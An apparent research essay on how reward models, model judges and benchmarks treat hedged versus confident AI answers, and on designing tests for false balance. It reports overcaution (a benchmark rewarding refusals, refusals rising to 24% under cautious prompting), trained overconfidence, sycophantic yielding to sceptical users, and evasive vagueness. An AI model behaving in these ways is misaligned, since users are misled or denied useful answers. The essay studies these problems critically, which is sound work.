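Hedges strongly affect whether readers rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people in the United States the openings, such as "I think it's...", of answers to hard questions about capital cities. The participants decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that opened with a confident phrase, but chose to look up about 90% of those that opened with a hedge. They relied on answers that opened with a plain "The answer is..." about as often as on those with a confident phrase, so a model that leaves out its doubts sounds certain to readers.

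Zhou and colleagues then had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds, with feedback after each. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero, as in a benchmark with a wrong-answer penalty of L = 1.

One group saw confident phrases only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. It averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the other 30, although the wording was reliable again by then. For a third group, the assistant needlessly hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds. This group averaged 66% in those rounds but recovered to 98%.

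Needless hedges did a lot of harm while they lasted, but the harm from false confidence lasted longer. Zhou and colleagues had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out careless ones, so ordinary readers may learn more slowly than the participants who remained.

The choice between relying on an answer and looking it up also doesn't fit contested evidence very well. Someone who looks up the migraine question will find a review that calls the effect uncertain. B's "probably" might prompt a reader to check, but C's reply already includes that finding.

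Readers can also misunderstand an accurate statement about evidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues give the example of processed meat, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified as a carcinogen in 2015. The classification meant that processed meat can cause cancer, but didn't measure how much it raises the risk. The classification caused widespread alarm, largely because the announcement didn't make this distinction clear.

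### From raters to the model's habits

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the chatbot may learn to avoid them.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a dislike of hedging in four public sets of comparisons and found a slight one. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters didn't favour those either.

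A reward model trained on these comparisons was much harsher. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with openings such as "I think it's" as the replies. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Reward models usually learn a scale on which a gap of d points means that raters would choose the higher-scoring reply with probability

1 / (1 + e^−d)

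On this scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. This is a much stronger preference than the comparisons themselves would justify, though the gap could be smaller for complete replies.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) found that the reward models they tested also favoured high numerical confidence scores, regardless of how good the reply was. They argue that this helps explain why training on human feedback makes models overstate their confidence.

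Newer reward models still mark down hedged answers. Fein and colleagues tested five models, including the leader of a public ranking and the older model that Zhou and colleagues had used. On questions from general knowledge to school mathematics, they compared answers that began "The answer is..." with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". All five models tended to score a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at telling it from a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

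The evidence for the last step, from reward model to chatbot, is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 not trained on human feedback used more hedges than confident phrases, while those trained on it did the reverse. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, which had this kind of reinforcement learning, with Command 52B, which didn't. Among replies that raters considered equally good, Llama's were more assertive. But these models also differ in other ways, and all of them are several years old.

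The bias in reward models pushes language models towards confident wording, but developers can outweigh it with other parts of training. GPT-5-mini's caution on SimpleQA is an example.

### When a lower mark is fair

A model that sounds less certain often also gives a worse answer. When Hosking and colleagues asked for cautious replies, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Command 52B responded to a request for a sloe gin recipe by saying that it didn't know much about that, but could explain how to make regular gin. Anyone who wanted the recipe would rightly give this a low mark. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when they compared error rates, but the remaining cautious replies also tended to be shorter.

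Hedging can also make a reply less useful. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) discusses chatbots that explain social situations to people who find them difficult, such as some autistic people. The paper argues that the more uncertainty markers a reply contains, the less useful it may be as training for the user, but it doesn't test this. The concern is reasonable, because someone who wants to learn why a friend took offence gets little from a reply that calls every interpretation possible.

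Sometimes the more hedged answer is the better one. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven open models marked answers to job-interview questions, and all of them scored hedged answers lower, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. One question asked for an explanation of Big-O notation, which programmers use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. The hedged answer said the notation "mainly" concerns the worst case, while the confident one left that word out. "Mainly" is correct, because programmers use the notation for average cases too. The two answers also differed in other details, so a judge could legitimately have preferred either.

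### Where the hedge is part of the answer

Datta and Baitalik's benchmark, Fein and colleagues' tests, and EMBER all try to hold content fixed, though the reservation about some of EMBER's phrases still applies. They can do this because their questions have known answers. For example, adding "I think" to the name of a capital city doesn't change which city it is. Zhou and colleagues' preference data, Hosking and colleagues' replies, and the interview answers vary in content as well as tone. None of these studies tests graders on questions chosen because the evidence is contested.

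On such questions, removing the hedge changes the content. Without its "probably" and its 60%, B's answer becomes A's "Yes, it works", which claims more than the review supports. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' ideal judge gives the same verdict with or without a hedge, so it would give A and B the same mark on the migraine question. Making judges ignore hedges would stop them from marking down honest uncertainty, but it would also stop them from marking down overconfidence.

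An evaluator could build a fairer test from Cochrane reviews, taking half the questions from reviews that found the effect uncertain and half from reviews that found a clear effect with high certainty. Each question would have a direct answer and a hedged one. A good grader would prefer the hedged answer in the first half and the direct answer in the second. A grader that favored either kind of answer regardless of the evidence would fail in one half.

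### Better instructions and separate marks

The easiest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried two changes on Llama 3 70B. In one, they warned the judge that words expressing certainty or doubt "may be deceiving", and in the other, they had it reason step by step before its verdict. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the right answer contained a hedge.

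| Instructions | Single answers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With the warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that the warning and the reasoning both made the judge more robust. This is true when the judge compares pairs of answers, but when it scores single answers, both changes increased the penalty for hedging, and reasoning more than quadrupled it. The warning may have made the judge more suspicious of hedges because it describes them as deceptive without explaining how to treat them.

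More specific instructions could work better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that model judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. The problem shrank substantially when the judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair. An evaluator could add a line to that rubric about when a hedge is appropriate.

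Using several judges may help less than it seems. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, majority voting didn't reliably improve judgments, because the judges' errors weren't independent. If every judge on a panel marks down hedged answers, taking a majority vote won't remove that bias.

Another approach is to mark each quality of an answer separately. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 model judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement was about how much each attribute should count. Keeping the judges' attribute marks but learning new weights for them from reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

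Separate marks work well for hedges because an evaluator can see and change how much weight a judge gives to expressed doubt. But many of the reference labels record which response people or models preferred, so weights learned from them could reproduce a dislike of hedges. The judges also agreed much less about factual accuracy, at 64.2% when they chose different winners, and separate marks can't correct a judge's factual errors.

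### Repairing the reward

Developers can also correct a reward model after training it. Fein and colleagues compared its internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and used the average difference to find a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity h for each new reply:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p has length 1, and α sets how much to remove. With α = 1, the reward models penalized hedges much less. They came to prefer a hedged answer on questions they would otherwise have got wrong, and still preferred a direct answer on those they got right. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

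The repair was less reliable when replies carried a label of low, medium or high confidence. A good reward model should give higher labels a better score when the answer is right. For one model, the correlation between the label it scored highest and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when α was 1, but fell to almost zero when α was 1.5. For another model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 when α was 1. Too strong a repair can remove useful information about whether the confidence was justified.

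Leng and colleagues instead tried two changes to training. One added examples with explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data. The other based the chatbot's reward partly on whether a reply scored above or below the chatbot's recent average. Both changes reduced calibration error with little effect on performance.

A developer can avoid the grader's preferences about wording by asking the model for a numerical confidence and scoring it against an answer key. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) does this with a reward equivalent to the MIT one. The method sharply reduced confident wrong answers and slightly improved accuracy. It worked better when the model wrote its confidence as a decimal than as a whole number.

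### Raters who can check the evidence

Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained and motivated raters, or carefully combining the judgments of several raters. For contested questions, training raters in how to treat hedges won't be enough, because they can't tell whether "probably" is justified without knowing the evidence. A neurologist who hasn't read the migraine trials might have the same trouble as a crowdworker.

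Evaluators could therefore give raters the review along with the replies, so that raters could check C's two statements about the literature and see that A's "Yes, it works" claims more than the literature supports. They could also give a model judge the same material and have experts mark a sample of the replies to find out whether the judge still penalises hedges that the review supports.

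## When does rewarding uncertainty produce evasion or false balance?

Suppose graders stop marking down justified hedges and give full marks to a reply that reports the conflicting migraine trials. A model trained on those marks may report conflicting evidence about everything, including whether smoking causes lung cancer. Such a model would give evasive answers to some questions and make settled science look open on others.

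### A model that hedges everything

A test with only contested questions can't detect whether a model also calls settled questions contested. If the test has 50 questions and gives a mark for each one the model flags as contested, a model that flags every question it ever sees gets full marks, while a more discerning model that flags 40 gets 80%.

Adding settled questions removes that advantage. With 50 of each kind, the score is

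(contested questions flagged / 50) − (settled questions flagged / 50)

| Model | Contested flagged | Settled flagged | Score on the mixed test | Score on contested questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flags | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Flags half at random | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50% |
| Discerning | 40 | 5 | 0.7 | 80% |

Any habit applied regardless of the question raises both shares equally, so it doesn't improve the score. Medical statisticians use the same formula, called Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests.

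Subtracting the share of settled questions on which a model hedges from the share of contested questions on which it hedges is safer than counting correctly handled questions. With 50 questions of each kind, the two methods rank models in the same order. But on a test with 90 contested questions and 10 settled ones, a model that always hedges would handle 90% correctly, while the difference between its shares would still be 0.

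With only a hundred questions, the discerning model's score of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. This is easily precise enough to distinguish it from a constant hedger, but not from a model whose true score is 0.6.

A score of 0.7 can also overstate how reliable a model's dispute reports would be in ordinary use, where contested questions are probably much rarer than in the test. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions that users ask are contested. The discerning model would flag 40 of those, along with 95 of the 950 settled ones, so about 70% of its dispute reports would be false. To penalize false reports more heavily, an evaluator can multiply the share of settled questions flagged by a weight w before subtracting it. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, a model then does best to flag a question only if it is more than w/(1 + w) sure that the question is contested, the same threshold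 as for an error penalty. With w = 3, the threshold is 75%, and the discerning model would score 0.5 and the constant hedger −2.

At least one published benchmark would give a perfect score to a model that refused every prompt. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) asks models to argue opposite sides of public controversies, such as whether sweatshops benefit poor countries, and measures whether the two replies express the same view. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a model that refuses both prompts gets full marks for that pair. These controversies are largely questions of value, but the formula would also reward refusal on questions of evidence.

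Gupta and colleagues publish refusal rates next to the scores, so readers can check whether refusing raised a model's score. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest among the chat models, at 68.8, and refused 30% of the prompts. The published rates imply that it averaged about 71 on the pairs where it refused neither prompt, so refusals didn't put it in first place.

### Answers too vague to be wrong

Unlike B's and C's replies, D's "It is hard to say" can't turn out to be false. It would stand whether a fourth migraine trial found a large benefit or none.

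The mixed test doesn't fully solve this problem. If the grader counts "it is hard to say" as a flag, a model that gives this reply to 40 contested questions and 5 settled ones also scores 0.7. It evidently distinguishes the two kinds of question, but its users learn nothing about the disputes. If the grader doesn't count vague replies as flags, a model can be vague about settled questions without losing marks.

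A stricter version of the test deals with both problems. The model earns credit on a contested question only if it correctly describes the disagreement or the weakness in the evidence, and it loses credit on a settled question unless it gives the right answer plainly. A model that gave D's reply to all hundred questions would score −1. A model that answered everything flatly, and got the settled questions right, would score 0. DebateQA already separates acknowledging a debate from describing it, but it has no settled questions, so it can't detect a model that says every question is debated.

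Checking a description takes more work than spotting a hedge. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes that a qualification can correct an overstatement, preserve a real limitation, or add a doubt that isn't in the source. All three weaken a sentence, so a program that counts hedges can't distinguish them. "Two of the trials were small" is a real limitation of the migraine evidence, but "the patients may have been taking other drugs" could be invented. The grader has to check both statements against the trials.

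### Who decides which questions are settled?

An evaluator has to sort questions into settled and contested before computing these scores. Formal assessments are a good place to start, but most contain more of one kind than the other. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* takes 770 claims from two editions of the US National Climate Assessment, a government report written by many experts. The experts had high or very high confidence in 76% of the claims and low confidence in only 13. An evaluator could easily find 50 settled questions there, but would have to look elsewhere for contested ones, for example in Cochrane reviews that ended in "uncertain effect".

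If those two sources were combined so that every settled question was about climate and every contested one about medicine, a model could get a perfect score by flagging all medical questions as contested. Matched pairs, with one settled and one contested question on the same topic, prevent this. For example, the evaluator could pair the contested supplement question with a settled one about whether triptans, a standard class of migraine drug, relieve attacks.

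Questions near the boundary are harder to classify. An evaluator could have two groups of experts sort the questions separately, then drop any that the groups classify differently. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because only the clearest cases remain. The dropped questions would still be useful as a separate, unlabeled set for examining how models answer them.

People who reject a scientific consensus will object to the label "settled". An evaluator can publish the evidence behind each label and change the label if a critic produces better evidence. Letting public disagreement decide the label would be a mistake, because false balance does the most harm on settled questions that the public disputes. A test that used only questions such as whether the Earth orbits the Sun would miss that harm.

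Labels for whether a question is contested also go out of date. In the early 1980s, most doctors doubted that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but by the mid-1990s they had accepted that bacteria cause most of them. A grader using an answer key from 1985 would penalize a model today for saying so plainly. A settled question can also become contested when a large trial fails to confirm an accepted treatment.

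Random labelling errors do limited damage. If 10% of the labels in each half of the test are wrong, a perfect model scores 0.8 instead of 1, and every other model's expected score shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Outdated labels are worse because they penalise the models with the most recent knowledge. The evaluator should therefore date each label and recheck it before reusing the test.

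### Do sceptical users push models into false balance?

People worried about false balance in journalism before they worried about it in chatbots. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff criticised how leading American newspapers covered global warming. False balance may have an additional cause in chatbots, since training on human ratings can teach a model to agree with the user. If a user doubts that vaccines are safe, the model might call the question open because that answer would please the user.

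In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models for this in July 2026, using prompts about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own view. Cheon varied the user's attitude from neutral through concerned to strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 replies. The main measure was how often the replies used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides as equal.

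None of the models retreated from the consensus in these single exchanges, but they responded to scepticism in three different ways. The figures are for climate questions.

| Model | Change in consensus-asserting language under strong scepticism | Cheon's name for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.119 (from 0.066 to 0.185) | Reactive assertion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.054 | Surface hedging |
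| Mistral-7B | +0.002 | Non-response |

Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often when the user doubted it. Qwen's tone softened but its position stayed the same, and Mistral hardly changed. Users who were concerned but not doubtful had almost no effect on any of the three models, so Llama and Qwen were reacting to the doubt.

Counting phrases is a crude measure because a reply can repeat "scientists agree" without becoming clearer. Cheon therefore had a separate judge compare pairs of Llama's replies. The judge found the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, which supports the result but suggests a smaller change than the threefold increase does.

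Under strong scepticism, Llama's consensus-asserting language rose by 0.133 in rebuttals of climate myths but fell by 0.050 in rebuttals of vaccine myths. Qwen was about as firm on vaccine facts as on climate facts. Testing Llama only on climate would have missed its weakness on vaccines, where bad advice can do direct harm.

The models' assertiveness also changed over five-turn conversations in which scepticism about climate grew. Llama's statements of established facts weakened by 0.38 points while its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50, so its average assertiveness barely moved. Qwen's replies became less assertive overall, and Mistral's became more assertive. This part of the experiment used few questions, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

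Cheon also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral looked robust only because it largely failed to register the user's doubt. That is plausible, but Mistral must register some of the doubt, because 72% is better than chance and the model did react after several turns.

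These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Cheon also tested them as released, so the results are weak evidence about a model that has later learned to score well by reporting disputes. Such a model might treat a user's doubt as a clue that the question is contested. An evaluator could check this by running the settled half of the mixed test twice, once with a neutral user and once with a doubtful one, and seeing whether the model raises more flags with the doubtful one.

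### When the user disputes the evidence supplied

User pressure changes models' answers much more easily when they have to choose a confidence level. The March 2026 study based on the National Climate Assessment gave 19 open models a claim and asked how confident the experts were in it, with four options from "very high" to "low". In some conditions the prompt also contained the experts' account of the evidence, then their list of research gaps, and finally their explanation of how confident they were. The user then pressed for a wrong answer at the far end of the scale by stating a belief, questioning the rating or citing other researchers.

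The table gives the share of correct answers when the user cited other researchers.

| Model | Claim only | With the evidence | With research gaps too | With the experts' confidence too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

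Mistral-7B got 52.9% right from the claim alone without pressure, so the user's remark eliminated nearly all of its correct answers. Supplying the evidence helped Mistral and Qwen but made Gemma and Llama more likely to give in to the user. The list of research gaps made Gemma and Llama do even worse. All four models did best when they also had the experts' confidence.

Admitting uncertainty without saying how much it matters may therefore give a doubter something to exploit. The experts' overall judgment limits what the gaps can imply. But the explanation of confidence usually includes the experts' rating, so a model could get the right answer by copying it. Some of the improvement in the last column must come from this copying, though the models still gave in surprisingly often after being given the answer.

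The pressure was also partly an instruction, because the printed prompts end with "Please rate it accordingly". A model that complies may be obeying the user rather than changing its assessment. In a real conversation, the reader would get much the same result either way, but a developer would need to know which had happened.

Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, probably gave almost the same answer every time. It got 54.2% right both with and without the appeal to other researchers, which makes it look immune to pressure, but always answering "high" would get 53.9%, because that is the right answer for 415 of the 770 claims. The model resembles one that always hedges, except that the answer it repeats is a confident one.

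### What developers ask for

Chatbot companies have published rules on when a model should express doubt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when the stakes are high.

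The ranking is hard to apply to the migraine question because it requires a known right answer. The document's list of reasons for uncertainty covers gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information, unclear requests, predictions, and matters nobody can know, such as private information, but not disagreement among experts about published evidence. A separate, more relevant passage on topics with several perspectives instructs the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, which rules out giving a fringe view equal space.

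The same document warns against "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" where no valid opposing view exists. In one example, a user says the Earth is flat. The approved reply mentions that some people believe this but adds that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. Reporting public doubt isn't false balance as long as the reply makes clear where the evidence points, so a grader shouldn't flag such a reply.

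Another example resembles the contrast between C and D. When asked why one company wants to buy another, the model should describe what reports suggest and note that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI counts a reply that it's "hard to say" and "all just speculation" as a violation. D would probably also fail OpenAI's rule on medical questions, which asks for information plus a short suggestion to see a professional where appropriate, because D gives only the suggestion.

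C's use of a percentage is a smaller problem. By default, OpenAI's models should express doubt in ordinary words unless someone asks for a percentage, so C should write "somewhat more likely than not" instead of "60%". An evaluator can still ask for the number separately.

These rules date from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026, when it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes also describe a March 2026 update to a ChatGPT model that, in response to user feedback, reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

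Published rules for model behavior are goals that models don't always meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's Model Spec "a north star" and introduces tests of how closely the company's models follow it.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mostly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith and used in training. It says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and should avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". Unnecessary hedging therefore violates this standard, as overconfidence does.

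The constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", being deliberately vague to avoid controversy or to placate people. Whether this applies to D depends on why it was vague, which a grader can't tell from the reply. But an evaluator can ask the same model for its best estimate in a new conversation. If it readily answers "about 60%", it had a view and withheld it.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to represent several perspectives on controversial subjects that lack empirical or moral consensus, and to remain factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. Settled questions don't call for several perspectives, even when people argue about them loudly. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for example for debate practice, so an evaluator should check Claude's instructions before calling a one-sided reply a failure.

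Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules could conflict with an answer key in different ways. Anthropic's calibration rule applies even when the evidence points away from the position of an official scientific or government body. If the key is based on that body's position, a model may lose marks for following the rule well. OpenAI's rule refers to both acceptance and evidence, but these can differ, as they did over stomach ulcers. Neither document explains how a model should tell whether it is justified in disagreeing with experts or is overconfident.

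### Report the dispute and stop, or add a credence?

People who agree that a model should report the migraine dispute can still disagree about whether it should then estimate how likely a benefit is. The model could end with "The trials conflict, and the review calls the effect uncertain," or it could go on to give an estimate, as C does.

There are good reasons to report the dispute and stop there. Anyone can check that report now, while the 60% estimate may remain unchecked for years. The number can also seem more precise than three uneven trials justify, and readers may remember it and forget the conflict. Similarly, the IPCC tells its authors not to assign a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low.

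Models also have a poor record with such numbers, as the EDB-Bio tests on biological hypotheses showed. A chatbot also talks to many people, and Askell and Carlsmith worry that if Claude nudged them all towards its own views, it could affect society far more than one person could. If millions of people received the same mistaken 60%, their errors would no longer cancel out.

The case for adding a credence is that it helps the person who asked decide what to do. Suppose a supply of the supplement costs £20, and relief from migraine would be worth £50 to the patient. Buying it makes sense if the chance of a benefit is above 40%. At C's 60%, the expected gain is £10, and at 30% it would be a loss of £5. "The trials conflict" is compatible with either figure, so it doesn't help the patient decide. Without a number from the model, the patient has to guess, probably with less information about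 the trials than the model has.

Reporting only that the evidence conflicts can also produce a mild form of false balance, even on a contested question. If the evidence favours one side by nine to one, a model that says only "the trials conflict" describes it in the same words as an even split. The climate study is consistent with this: research gaps alone made some models easier to mislead, while the experts' overall confidence helped. However, the study tested models reading text, and people may react differently.

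A credence also gives the evaluator something to score when a decisive trial reports.

| Reply | Standard: report the dispute and stop | Standard: report it and add a credence |
|---|---|---|
| C | Full marks, with nothing extra for the 60% | Full marks for the report now, and a score for the 60% after a decisive trial |
| C without its last sentence | Full marks | Marks for the report only |
| D | No marks | No marks |

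D fails either way because it neither reports the dispute nor estimates the chance of a benefit, so people who dislike numerical estimates have no reason to defend evasive answers.

For someone who has to decide, adding a credence is the better standard, provided that the model's credences are informative. An evaluator can test this on questions that trials settled after the model's training ended. If the credences score no better than a constant 50%, the model should only describe the dispute. If they score better, withholding them deprives the reader of useful information.
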